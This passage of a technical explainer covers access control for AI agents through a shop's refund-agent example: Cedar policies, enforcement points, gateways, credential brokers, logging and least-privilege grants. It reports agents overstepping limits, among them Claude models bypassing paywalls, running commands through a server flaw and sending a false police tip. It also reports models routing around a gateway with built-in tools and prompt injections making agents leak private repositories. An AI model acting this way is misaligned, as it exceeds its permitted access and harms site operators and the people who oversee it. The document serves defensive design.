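Here *s* is the subject (the refund agent), *a* the action, *r* the resource (the order) and *e* everything else about the request. The function returns true only if all five conditions hold. Hu and colleagues use "environment" more narrowly, for facts such as the time or the current threat level, and they treat an operation as a value with no attributes. Their definitions leave no obvious place for the refund amount, so some policy languages accept a separate record of facts about the request.

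To write the function, the shop also has to state its policy precisely. "Refunds are limited to $200" could mean $200 per refund, per order or per day, and Hu and colleagues warn that policies in ordinary language are often ambiguous in this way. The function above limits each refund separately. A daily limit would need another attribute, the total refunded so far today, which the payments tool would have to update after every refund.

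### From request to decision

Two components handle the request. The policy enforcement point intercepts it and carries out the decision, and the policy decision point evaluates the rules. For the $150 refund, they work as follows:

1. The agent sends its request. The enforcement point, which here is code inside the payments tool, stops the request before any money moves.
2. The enforcement point collects the facts it has verified. It takes the agent's name from the certificate, Dana's name and the ticket number from a signed token, and the order and amount from the request itself.
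3. It asks the decision point whether this agent may refund $150 on order 4417.
4. Someone has to find out which order ticket 812 concerns and who handles it. Either component can look this up in the ticket database. Hu and colleagues call such a source a policy information point.
5. The decision point evaluates the policies with these values and returns allow or deny.
6. The enforcement point pays or refuses the refund and records the decision.

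The two components can run in one program or on separate machines. A central decision point lets a company apply the same rules everywhere, but every service then depends on it. An attacker who impersonated it could approve every request. Hu and colleagues therefore call for strong mutual authentication between the components, which mutual TLS can provide.

They also warn that a company can lose accountability if it bases decisions on attributes without recording who made each request. The log entry for the refund should include the agent's name, Dana's name, and the attributes that determined the outcome.

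### The refund policy in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It has been a project of the CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, since October 2025. AWS also uses it to control agents' tool calls in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. In Cedar, the refund policy looks like this:

```
permit (
    principal == Workload::"spiffe://shop.example/agent/refund",
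    action == Action::"refund",
    resource
) when {
    context.ticket.order == resource &&
    context.ticket.assignee == context.user &&
    context.amount <= 200
};
```

The scope, in parentheses, limits the policy to refunds by the refund agent. The `when` part contains the remaining conditions, joined by `&&` ("and"). The `context` record contains the facts about this request. The amounts are whole dollars, although Cedar also has a decimal type.

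Suppose ticket 812 concerns order 4417 and belongs to Dana, while order 5120 belongs to a different customer. The agent makes three requests for Dana on ticket 812:

| Request | Refund agent? | Ticket's order? | Dana's ticket? | At most $200? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 on order 4417 | yes | yes | yes | yes | allow |
| $250 on order 4417 | yes | yes | yes | **no** | deny |
| $150 on order 5120 | yes | **no** | not evaluated | not evaluated | deny |

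Cedar evaluates the conditions from left to right and stops at the first false one. The $250 request fails the amount condition. The request on order 5120 fails because ticket 812 is for a different order, so Cedar never checks the amount, which would have passed.

This result depends on where the ticket number comes from. If the agent could choose the number, it could name ticket 813, which concerns order 5120. The assignee condition would block the request if a colleague handled ticket 813, but not if Dana did. The number should therefore come from a signed token that covers only the ticket Dana gave to the agent.

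### Default deny and conflicting rules

Cedar refused both requests because no `permit` policy matched, even though no rule explicitly forbade them. This is default deny, the same idea as Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

Policies can also forbid. Suppose the shop's fraud team adds this one:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { resource.underInvestigation };
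```

If the team is investigating order 4417, the $150 request matches both a `permit` and a `forbid` policy. Every policy system needs a way to resolve such conflicts, which Hu and colleagues call a metapolicy, or a policy about policies. In Cedar, a `forbid` policy always wins. With permit policies *P*₁, *P*₂, … and forbid policies *F*₁, *F*₂, …, the decision is

`allow = (P₁ OR P₂ OR …) AND NOT (F₁ OR F₂ OR …)`

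The order of the policies makes no difference. In a system where the first matching rule decides, someone could accidentally disable the fraud rule by adding a new rule above it. The fraud team can also read its own policy and know what it does without checking anyone else's.

The disadvantage is that nobody can grant an exception by adding a `permit` policy. To let managers approve refunds during an investigation, the shop would have to change the `forbid` policy. Similarly, a $200 limit in a `permit` condition restricts only what that policy grants, so another policy could allow a $250 refund with a manager's approval. Moving the limit to a `forbid` policy would apply it to every refund.

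XACML, an older standard, instead lets the policy's author choose how to combine rules. One option, permit-unless-deny, allows any request that no rule denies, so if the author forgets a deny rule, the requests it should have blocked go through.

Cedar returns diagnostics with each decision, including a list of the policies that determined it. If a `forbid` policy caused a refusal, the list identifies that policy, but if no policy matched, the list is empty. A shop that wants its logs to show why a refund failed may therefore prefer explicit `forbid` policies for its main limits. Hu and colleagues recommend that people who are refused access have a way to find out why and correct the problem. They also note that in some settings, hiding the rules makes it harder for someone to gain access by manipulating attributes.

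### Missing attributes

If a Cedar policy refers to an attribute that the request lacks, evaluating the policy produces an error, and Cedar ignores the policy when deciding the request. Ignoring a `permit` policy is safe because it can only turn an allow into a deny, but ignoring a `forbid` policy can allow a request that the policy was meant to block.

Suppose the shop moves the $200 limit out of the `permit` policy and into this one:

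```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 200 };
```

Suppose also that the payments tool treats a request without an amount as a full refund, and that order 4417 cost $900. If the agent leaves out the amount, the `forbid` policy fails with an error and Cedar ignores it. The `permit` policy no longer mentions the amount, so it matches, and the tool refunds $900.

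The shop can prevent this by forbidding every refund that does not have an acceptable amount:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless { context has amount && context.amount <= 200 };
```

The `has` operator checks whether the attribute exists. Without an amount, the condition after `unless` is false, so the policy applies and Cedar refuses the refund.

Cedar skips any policy that produces an error. Its documentation gives the reason: if an error caused a denial instead, an application with 100 working policies might refuse every request after someone added a faulty 101st. Skipping is still the only option in version 4.11.0, but Cedar reports any errors along with its decision, so the enforcement point can refuse the request if there are any. For a tool that pays out money, a temporary outage is probably better than failing to enforce a limit.

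A company can also catch such mistakes before it uses a policy. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a validator that compares policies with a schema, a list of the attributes that each kind of request and object has. If the schema marks `amount` as optional, the validator rejects any policy that reads it without first checking for it with `has`. The researchers proved that a policy that passes cannot fail because of a missing attribute, as long as the request and the data match the schema. The enforcement point therefore has to check each request against the schema too. Arithmetic on very large numbers can still fail in a policy that passes.

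### Who vouches for each attribute

The refund policy produces the right decision only if the attributes it uses are correct. Different parties vouch for different attributes, and each attribute can become outdated or be forged in its own way.

| Attribute | Who vouches for it | How it goes stale | How someone could forge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload name | certificate authority | the agent's prompt or tools change while its certificate stays valid | steal the private key |
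| Owner | the company's register of agents | the owner leaves or changes teams | edit the register |
| Delegating user | authorization server, in a signed token | the user loses a permission after the server issues the token | steal the token and the key it is tied to |
| Task | ticket system, with the ticket number in a signed token | someone closes or reassigns the ticket | edit the ticket, or choose another if the number isn't signed |
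| Model version | deployment records, or attestation by the model's host | the provider changes the model but keeps its name | report the approved version from a compromised machine |
| Data sensitivity | the data's owner or a scanning tool | someone adds private data to a file after it was labeled | change the label |
| Amount | the payments tool, which reads it from the request | the request changes after the check | alter an unsigned request at a gateway |
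| Time | the decision point's own clock | the clock drifts | tamper with the clock or its time source |
| Approval | an approval service that records who approved what | the order or amount changes after the approval | reuse an approval from another refund |

An access decision should not rely on attributes that the agent states about itself. If the refund request contains `"approved": true`, the payments tool should ignore that field and ask the approval service. Hu and colleagues apply the same principle to people, who should not be able to change their own security clearance. The tool can safely use the refund amount, even though the agent chooses it, because the tool pays exactly the amount it has checked, so the agent gains nothing by giving a false figure.

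An agent may also be able to change an attribute indirectly. If the refund agent is allowed to edit tickets, it could change the order on ticket 812 from 4417 to 5120 and then request the refund on order 5120, which would meet every condition in the policy. Hu and colleagues state that a subject must not be able to modify an object's attributes to influence a decision. The shop should therefore stop the refund agent from editing a ticket's order field, even if it may edit the rest. If software fills in that field from the customer's message, perhaps using a language model, the customer also has some control over it.

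Storing copies of attributes speeds up decisions, but the copies can be out of date. Suppose the decision point keeps ticket data for 60 seconds. If a supervisor takes ticket 812 away from Dana at 10:00:00, the agent may still be able to issue a refund for her until 10:01:00. Hu and colleagues give the example of a ship with an unreliable connection. It can reasonably download its crew's attributes in advance because the crew rarely changes during a voyage. In the shop, the agent's owner and the sensitivity of a database are similarly stable, but the payments tool should look up tickets and approvals for every refund.

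A system can also record information about the attributes themselves, such as their source, age and reliability. Hu and colleagues call these metaattributes and note that a policy can use them. For example, the shop could refuse refunds when its ticket data is more than a minute old. Surapani and colleagues would also consider where the content that prompted a tool call came from, which matters when an agent reads messages from strangers.

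### Comparison with roles and relationships

Role-based access control (RBAC) gives permissions to roles and roles to subjects. The shop could create a role called `refunder`, allow it to issue refunds and assign it to the refund agent. RBAC is easy to understand, and an administrator can look at the agent's roles to see what it may do. But with the role alone, the shop can't set different rules for order 4417 and order 5120, or for refunds of $150 and $250.

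Making roles more specific quickly multiplies them. Suppose the shop's agents perform five tasks and use four classes of data in three environments (development, testing and production), and some actions require approval. A separate role for every combination gives

`5 tasks × 4 data classes × 3 environments × 2 approval states = 120 roles`

Hu and colleagues call this role explosion. Assigning several simpler roles to each agent doesn't solve the problem, because RBAC normally adds the roles' permissions together. An agent with a `refunds` role and a `testing` role could do everything either role allows, not only issue refunds in testing.

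With ABAC, the shop might need only eight rules. Five `permit` policies would cover the tasks, and three `forbid` policies would block requests that involve data above the agent's clearance, the wrong environment or a missing approval. This works because each restriction applies the same way to every task.

The saving shrinks as exceptions accumulate. For example, refunds might need approval only in production, while address changes need it only for confidential data. In the extreme case, the shop would have to decide and check each of the 120 combinations separately, just as with roles, even if it could combine some of them by listing several tasks in one rule.

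ABAC also saves little if most combinations never occur. A shop with three agents, each performing one task in one environment, needs only three roles. Hu and colleagues caution that the cost of maintaining attributes and policies can outweigh the benefits of ABAC, and don't recommend it for every access problem.

Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) follows links between people and things. In Google's Zanzibar, which manages permissions for the company's cloud products, a user might be able to read a document because they belong to a group with access to its folder. The refund policy has a similar chain, in which Dana handles ticket 812, which concerns order 4417. ReBAC handles such chains well, but a $200 limit isn't a relationship. According to Cutler and colleagues, Zanzibar doesn't support attribute-based rules.

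The three models overlap. Hu and colleagues treat RBAC as roughly a special case of ABAC in which the only attribute is the role, and Cedar can express all three models in one policy. The shop could use a role to decide which agents may issue refunds, the link between ticket and order to decide which refunds they may issue, and an attribute to limit the amount.

ABAC makes it harder to tell an auditor in advance who has access to something than a role-based system does, since roles provide a list. Hu and colleagues note that a company using ABAC may have to simulate a request from every known subject, and the answer can change whenever an attribute does.

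### What automated analysis can prove

Even many tests can miss a mistake in a policy, because each test tries only one example. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) argues that this matters more now that AI agents write policies, because an agent may fit a policy too closely to its tests. If the only tests for the refund limit were $150 and $250, an agent could pass both with a policy that refuses exactly $250 and allows every other amount. Google has therefore added formal verification to CEL, another language for writing such rules.

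Formal analysis considers every possible request at once. For Cedar, a program translates the policies into a logical formula. A solver, which searches for values that make a formula true, then checks whether any request would violate a requirement. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the requirement holds for all requests and data that match the schema. Otherwise, the analysis returns a specific request as a counterexample.

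This method can find a mistake in the refund policy above. If the shop requires every refund to be between $1 and $200, it can write a second policy that permits exactly those amounts and use the solver to check whether the refund policy allows any others. The solver could return a refund of −$1, which satisfies `context.amount <= 200`. Depending on the payments tool, a negative refund might charge the customer. Adding `context.amount > 0` fixes the policy, but the analysis finds the mistake only if someone thinks to include the lower limit in the second policy.

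The same method can show whether two sets of policies allow exactly the same requests, which is useful when someone reorganizes them. Cutler and colleagues describe a to-do list application in which a rewritten rule was meant only to stop interns from creating lists. The analysis showed that it also stopped an intern from requesting an overview of the lists he owned.

In *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026), a demonstration tool found possible mistakes in three of eight sets of example policies. Each query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, so a company could run these checks every time someone changes a policy. Torlak also proved that five analyses used at AWS are correct, assuming the solver works properly.

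This kind of analysis requires a fairly simple language. Cedar has no general loops, so its designers can guarantee that the translation is exact and that the question given to the solver always has an answer. Rego, a widely used alternative, can express more complicated rules. Cutler and colleagues say a similar tool for Rego would be difficult to build, because no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent in the type of language Rego is based on.

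The proofs cover the policies but not the facts the policies rely on. An analysis can show that the refund agent may refund only the order on the ticket, but it can't show that the ticket lists the right order, that $200 is a sensible limit, or that the payments tool requests a decision before it pays.

### Decision times

Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar with Rego and OpenFGA, an open-source system modeled on Zanzibar. One test used an application similar to Google Drive, with between 5 and 50 each of users, groups, documents and folders. For each size, they measured 100,000 requests. The table gives times in microseconds (millionths of a second):

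| System | Median, smallest test | Median, largest test | 99th percentile, smallest test | 99th percentile, largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 | 5 | under 10 | under 10 |
| OpenFGA | 89 | 219 | 283 | 3,012 |
| Rego | 76 | 676 | 391 | 1,933 |

Across three applications, Cedar was about 29 to 35 times faster at the median than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. Most of the researchers worked at AWS, which developed Cedar, and some of the test conditions favored it. The tested version of OpenFGA kept its data in a store meant mainly for debugging. The Rego policies computed group memberships during each decision, and the researchers acknowledge that computing them in advance would make Rego scale much better. The software versions date from 2024 or earlier.

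Having many policies need not slow Cedar down much, because it can select only those whose scope could match the request. In tests with many policies generated for individual users and documents, this selection made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average.

At 5 microseconds per decision, a small company can answer even the auditor's question by checking every combination. For 200 agents, 10 actions and 50,000 orders, that takes 100 million decisions, or about eight minutes on one processor core. Including different amounts, tickets and times would multiply that number, making formal analysis more practical.

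These measurements exclude the time to fetch attributes, which for the refund is likely to be much longer than the evaluation. If the ticket database takes 2 milliseconds to respond, the lookup takes 400 times as long as a 5-microsecond evaluation and about three times as long as Rego's slowest median in the table.

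## Where access checks are placed in agent systems

A correct policy protects the shop's money only if some program requests a decision before each refund and enforces it. So far, this enforcement point has been code inside the payments tool. A company can also put it inside the agent program, in a separate process that runs alongside the agent, or at a gateway that many agents share.

### Four places for the enforcement point

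| Place | Connection identity | Tool arguments | User | Data returned | How a request can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | only the agent's own | all | from the program's session | all | other code in the program makes the call, or an intruder turns the check off |
| Companion process | the agent's | if it can decrypt and parse the request | from a token | if it can decrypt and parse the reply | the traffic takes another route, or the action is local |
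| Shared gateway | the agent's | if it can decrypt and parse the request | from a token | if it can decrypt and parse the reply | the agent connects to the tool directly or uses a built-in tool |
| Resource | the last program to connect | all | from a token | all | the same data is available somewhere else |

A check inside the agent program has the most context. The refund agent's program has the whole conversation, so the check can determine whether an order number came from the ticket or from a customer's message. It can also remove card numbers from a tool's reply before the reply reaches the model. However, the check covers only the calls that pass through it. If a developer adds a second function that contacts the payments tool, or the model can run shell commands, a request may leave the program unchecked.

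Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, argues that a permission system inside a compromised process is compromised too. This is true if an intruder controls the program, and it is often true of coding agents, which can edit files and run commands. Kodathala cites a flaw in a popular coding agent that let malicious settings in a code repository take effect when the agent opened the repository. The argument is weaker for the refund agent, because a prompt injection changes the model's output but not the program's code.

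A companion process usually runs in its own container and handles the agent's network traffic. It can hold the agent's private key, or exchange the agent's tokens as the proxy in Red Hat's Kagenti demonstration does. A shell command in the agent's container then can't read the key or change the rules. But the companion process can't control local actions, such as editing a file, and it can miss network traffic unless the machine's settings force all traffic through it.

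A gateway applies one set of rules to many agents, and a security team can update the rules without modifying the agents. If the gateway can't parse a request, it can decide whether a refund agent may contact the payments tool, but not whether a $150 refund is acceptable.

The payments tool can check every refund request, whichever route the request takes. It also has the latest facts, such as whether someone has already refunded order 4417. However, when a gateway makes the connection, the tool has to rely on signed requests or tokens to identify the agent and user. The tool also protects only its own interface, so if the payments database accepts direct logins, a program with the database password can change records without going through the tool.

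For refunds, the deciding access check should be in the payments tool. A gateway is still useful as a second check, and for tools whose own checks are weak.

### How aiAuthZ works

Kodathala's aiAuthZ is a gateway on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. It identifies the person behind each tool call, whereas mutual TLS would identify the agent's program. Every user has a secret key, and the user's software computes a checksum for each message:

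`HMAC-SHA256(user's key, user ‖ session ‖ SHA-256(message) ‖ random number ‖ time)`

The gateway rejects a message if its checksum is wrong, its random number has appeared before, or its timestamp is more than 300 seconds off. It ties the session to the first verified user. Each tool call must then include the identifier of that user's latest verified message, which expires after a set period.

If an employee without refund rights tells the agent they have a manager's approval, the model may act on the claim, but the gateway still applies that employee's role. But if a customer's message misleads the agent while it is working for an employee who has refund rights, the call has that employee's permissions, so this identity check doesn't help.

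The policy Kodathala describes first checks whether the user's role may use the tool. It then checks the arguments against lists of permitted or forbidden file paths, web addresses and recipients, and limits the size of writes and the number of calls. This is narrower than full ABAC. For example, the rules couldn't check whether order 4417 belongs to ticket 812. The agent's program authenticates with a service token, not a client certificate.

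### The aiAuthZ results

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email, chat, files and shell access. Each model attempted each scenario five times at different randomness settings. Kodathala counted a scenario as refused only if the model did not make the dangerous call in any of the five runs, so the refusal figures are worst-case.

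| Scenarios refused | Models |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8 (100%) | Fable 5 |
| 6 of 8 (75%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2, MiMo V2.5 Pro, MiniMax M3, Sonnet 5 |
| 5 of 8 (62%) | GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2.6, Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| 4 of 8 (50%) | GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5, Opus 4.8 |
| 3 of 8 (38%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 1 of 4 (25%) | Qwen3 Max |

The 14 fully tested models refused between 38% and 100% of the scenarios. Qwen3 Max completed only four scenarios because its provider limited requests. Opus 4.8 cost the most per case, about 20 times as much as the cheapest model, yet refused only half of the attacks.

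Across all 15 models, 44 of the 116 combinations of model and scenario produced a dangerous call. With the gateway, no dangerous call reached a tool, so the attack success rate was 0% for every model. As Kodathala acknowledges, this result follows from the rules, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the agent's owner and the test setup fixed the caller as someone else. It still shows that the outcome no longer depended on which model the agent used.

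Evaluating the policy took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. A gateway on another machine would add a network round trip to that.

A second comparison, on nine case studies from *Agents of Chaos*, shows more clearly what the user's identity contributes. The full design blocked all nine attacks, while a version that checked only arguments blocked four. In the other five, the attacker impersonated someone entitled to use a tool such as the shell. A policy that doesn't check who is calling must either allow or forbid the tool for everyone. A version modeled on Prakash's delegation tokens blocked none, because it had no rules about arguments. Kodathala rebuilt the policy logic of these alternatives rather than running the original systems.

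The third test used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides prompt injections in the data an agent reads. The attacker's instructions arrived under the legitimate user's identity, so the gateway relied on a list of known payees. The gateway blocked all seven attacker-directed calls from the two models tested, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models.

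No attack had succeeded against either model in the 20 trials without a defense, so on this test the gateway reduced utility somewhat without lowering the measured attack success rate. The shop would face the same trade-off if its payments tool paid only to bank accounts already on file, since some customers change banks.

Kodathala did not compare the gateway with a defense inside the agent program, so it's unclear how much security the separate machine adds beyond the rules.

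### Bypass through built-in tools

The gateway failed completely when the agent had another way to act. Kodathala connected it to two agent programs that came with their own shell, file and web tools. When those tools stayed enabled, the model used them for the sensitive action, so the gateway never checked it. This needn't have been deliberate evasion, because the model had two tools for the same job and only one went through the gateway.

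Kodathala proposes three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

1. A program scans the agent's settings and reports an error if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. The company has to run it after every change, not only at setup.
2. The agent runs on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, without access to the host machine's files. A built-in web tool may still run, but it can't reach anything outside.
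3. The gateway keeps the secrets that other services require, so a call that bypasses it has no valid credential.

By default, aiAuthZ returns only an allow or deny decision and leaves the agent's program to carry out the call, so a hijacked program could ignore a denial. The gateway enforces its decision only if it forwards permitted calls itself or the agent has no other route.

### Credential brokers

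The third remedy is a credential broker, a program that keeps passwords and API keys off the agent's host and uses them on the agent's behalf. If the shop's bank accepts only an API key, the agent sends the broker a payment request with a placeholder such as `BANK_KEY`. The broker checks the request against the policy, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request to the bank, so neither the model nor the agent's program receives the key.

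*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform for running agents that uses a related method. The platform gives a secret only to the container that needs it, usually one running a tool server. The agent's program runs in a different container, with separate files and processes.

Secure token storage alone protects less than a broker that makes calls for the agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP01 Implement strong authentication for agent identities* describes an encrypted token vault that prevents one agent from retrieving another's tokens. If the agent's program retrieves its own token from such a vault, an intruder in that program can copy it. A broker avoids this because the program never needs the token.

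A hijacked agent can still request anything the policy permits from the broker. The broker also becomes a valuable target because it holds keys for many services.

### Controls that are on by default

Google Cloud checks access at both the gateway and the resource. According to Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security*, every agent deployed on its managed platform automatically receives a SPIFFE ID and a certificate. By default, the agent must use mutual TLS and a token tied to its certificate to reach the gateway. The gateway ends that TLS connection, so Google requires DPoP for the next step. Google's own services then verify that two proofs, one from the agent's deployment and one from the gateway, came from the same private key.

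By default, the gateway also refuses access to any resource that an administrator hasn't explicitly authorized and any tool missing from the company's registry. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* lists several ways to weaken or extend these defaults. Administrators can permit unregistered tools or switch to a dry-run mode that records decisions without enforcing them. Scanning for prompt injection is optional. Another setting turns off the token protection for companies whose agents need to share tokens.

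Google labels the gateway a preview, and its coverage has gaps. It can extract attributes for policies only from MCP traffic. The built-in permissions can depend on a tool's name and whether the tool only reads data, so the shop would need a custom decision service or the payments tool itself to enforce its $200 limit. The gateway doesn't apply these permissions to requests from users to agents. A Google tutorial describes the gateway as handling outbound requests from agents "configured to use the gateway". To prevent developers from choosing a different gateway, a company has to add a separate organization-wide policy.

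Agyn checks access in the network. Each running copy of an agent receives its own certificate when it starts and connects through a private network that uses mutual TLS. A companion process handles this without changes to the agent. ABAC rules determine which services the agent can reach, and the network blocks any connection they don't explicitly allow. A separate relationship-based system controls who may configure an agent or read its conversations.

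Agyn's network rules can keep the refund agent away from the payroll database, but they don't limit the size of a refund. Benkovich and Valkov list enforced spending caps as unfinished work. They compare Agyn's features with those of four other platforms but report no attack tests.

### Controls that are only advised

AWS's security guidance recommends much of what Google enables automatically, but AWS customers have to set it up. The guidance calls for mutual TLS between agents, automated certificate renewal, and revocation that cuts off access within minutes.

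AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* divides companies into five levels of maturity. At the first, agents share API keys and the logs don't clearly separate their actions from people's. At the second, each agent has its own role. By the fourth, services receive the user's identity in signed tokens and apply that user's permissions, and the agent never holds the user's credentials. The guidance also describes how access tends to grow when an agent gets an "access denied" error and someone adds the permission without asking whether the agent should have needed it.

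The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published advice but no binding rules for agents. Its cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, began by asking questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), such as how companies should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) advises against giving agents their users' passwords or permanent API keys. It points to AuthZEN, a standard interface that enforcement points can use to consult an external decision point. It also suggests running agents on employees' own computers inside a tightly controlled container.

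NIST also warns against relying too much on human approval. A user who is constantly asked for permission learns to click "allow" without reading. If Dana had to approve every ticket lookup, she might pay less attention when the agent asked to move money.

In October, NIST published ten principles for AI agent identity and authorization. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) presents them, and Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them. The principles call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for separating what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle.

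### Which decisions to log

The payments tool should log both refusals and approvals. Refusals can reveal an attack or a faulty rule, but if the agent misuses access it rightly has, the evidence is among the approvals. A useful entry for Dana's refund might contain:

```
time      2026-12-01 10:00:04 UTC
agent     spiffe://shop.example/agent/refund, copy 7f3d
user      dana
task      ticket 812
request   refund $150 on order 4417
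facts     ticket order = 4417, assignee = dana, both read at 10:00:04
decision  allow, under version 12 of the refund policy
result    paid, refund number 20931
```

Logging the policy version and the facts lets an investigator reproduce the decision after someone has changed the rules or reassigned the ticket. Logging the result matters because an approved refund may still fail at the bank. The shop should also log failed authentications, policy changes, uses of the credential broker, and any period when a gateway ran in dry-run mode.

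Comparing the tool's log with the gateway's log can reveal a bypass. If every refund should pass through the gateway, each refund in the tool's log should have a matching entry in the gateway's log. A refund with no matching entry bypassed the gateway.

An agent shouldn't be able to change its own log. aiAuthZ links log entries in a chain of hashes, as Nguyen and Husain's system does, but someone who controls the whole database could recalculate every hash. Kodathala therefore recommends regularly copying the latest hash to storage that nobody can overwrite. An outsider would also have to trust the gateway's operator, because the gateway holds every user's key and could create a valid message in any user's name.

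Tool arguments often contain personal data, which a company may have to delete later. aiAuthZ erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and decisions, so the hash chain can still be verified.

### Ending sessions when the risk changes

An agent that was trustworthy at 10:00 may show signs of compromise at 10:05. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* argues that systems should reduce or revoke an agent's privileges when its behavior changes materially. Revoking the agent's certificate isn't enough, because open connections can continue, and even a few more minutes of access can be harmful.

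The shop could respond in this order:

1. Mark the refund agent as suspended in the data that the decision point uses, with a `forbid` policy for suspended agents. The next refund request fails, provided that the payments tool asks for a new decision each time.
2. Close the agent's open connections and cancel its session tickets, so that it can't resume them.
3. Stop issuing certificates and tokens to the agent, and revoke those it has.
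4. Stop the agent's process and cancel any jobs it has queued.

The second step matters most for long transfers. If the agent has already started downloading a customer list, it won't send a new request that the decision point could refuse, so the enforcement point has to cut off the transfer. Closing a connection can also leave the shop unsure whether the last refund went through. Staff can use the refund's unique number to check before they pay it again.

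Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic cutoff that the company uses when testing its own models. A classifier checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, the system blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Weaker signals may justify a milder response. AWS recommends alarms for agents that authenticate from unexpected addresses or at unusual times, but a legitimate agent may trigger these when it moves to another machine. The shop could let such an agent keep reading tickets but block refunds until someone investigates. Otherwise, an attacker could shut down the shop's refunds by setting off alarms.

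### Websites that don't require these checks

All of these controls depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the resource or the agent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The models submitted forms they should not have, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

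Client certificates and access rules on Anthropic's side could not have made the websites whose limits its models bypassed check who was calling. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a state agency's public dashboard that gave every visitor a token, which a model used to query the database without paying. The token was valid, but it didn't show who held it or whether the holder had paid. On October 25, Anthropic also confirmed that Claude had bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's aggregate voter counts. The Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the model did not access the voter registration system or change any records.

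Public websites can't simply require certificates from visitors, because human visitors don't have them, and NIST notes that consumer-facing services may struggle to distinguish an agent from a human. A site can still protect its paid data by checking each account's rights at the database, whether the request comes from a human or an agent.

The operator can also place an enforcement point where the agent's traffic leaves its own network. Instructions to the model can't replace this check. In one evaluation, a model was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. In another, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but didn't mention submitting forms. A rule at the network exit that blocked form submissions would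 have prevented the submissions in both cases.

The same rule could have triggered an alarm. The model sent the police tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28.

Even controls at the operator's end can miss requests if they check only one form of an action. Several models used outside services to get around a limit Anthropic had placed on some of its web tools. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An agent that needs the web can't work under such a ban, so its operator has to decide which sites it may visit and what it may send them.

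## Writing policies that grant an agent only what its task needs

An enforcement point applies whatever policy it has, even one that allows far too much. For the refund agent, someone has to decide which tools, orders and amounts to allow, which is difficult because the agent's needs change with each ticket.

### Why broad grants are common

A policy that grants an agent everything it might ever need is easy to write, but it allows more than a given task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep their projects in repositories. An older type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and lets it use them in every repository its user can access. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes two tools, both read-only. In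 one reported attack, an instruction hidden in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private ones. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access.

Conventional systems also accumulate unused access. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more access than they needed.

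Standard permissions are often too coarse to limit an agent to its task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth scope covers a type of operation, such as starting a transfer, but not its arguments. Users don't supply the missing limits either. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding agents received a casual request to tidy a folder, and three deleted a backup file of credentials along with the trash.

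A company also can't rely on the model to use only the access it needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. According to *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), agents do this more often after a weaker tool temporarily fails, and instructions in the prompt then help only a little.

### From a request to a grant

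Suppose Dana tells the refund agent, "Refund the customer in ticket 812 for the broken lamp." The lamp cost $150. Surapani and colleagues suggest limiting access at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, which arguments it may use, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent may receive. For this task, the grant could be:

| Tool | Permitted arguments | Data returned | Calls | Expires |
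|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | ticket 812 | messages, order number | 5 | 10:15 |
| Read order | order 4417 | items, prices, earlier refunds | 5 | 10:15 |
| Refund | order 4417, more than $0 and at most $150, to the original payment method | confirmation | 1 | 10:15, or once paid |

The agent can't edit tickets, send email or start sub-agents, because nothing in the grant allows it. It also doesn't receive the customer's card number, which the payments tool already has.

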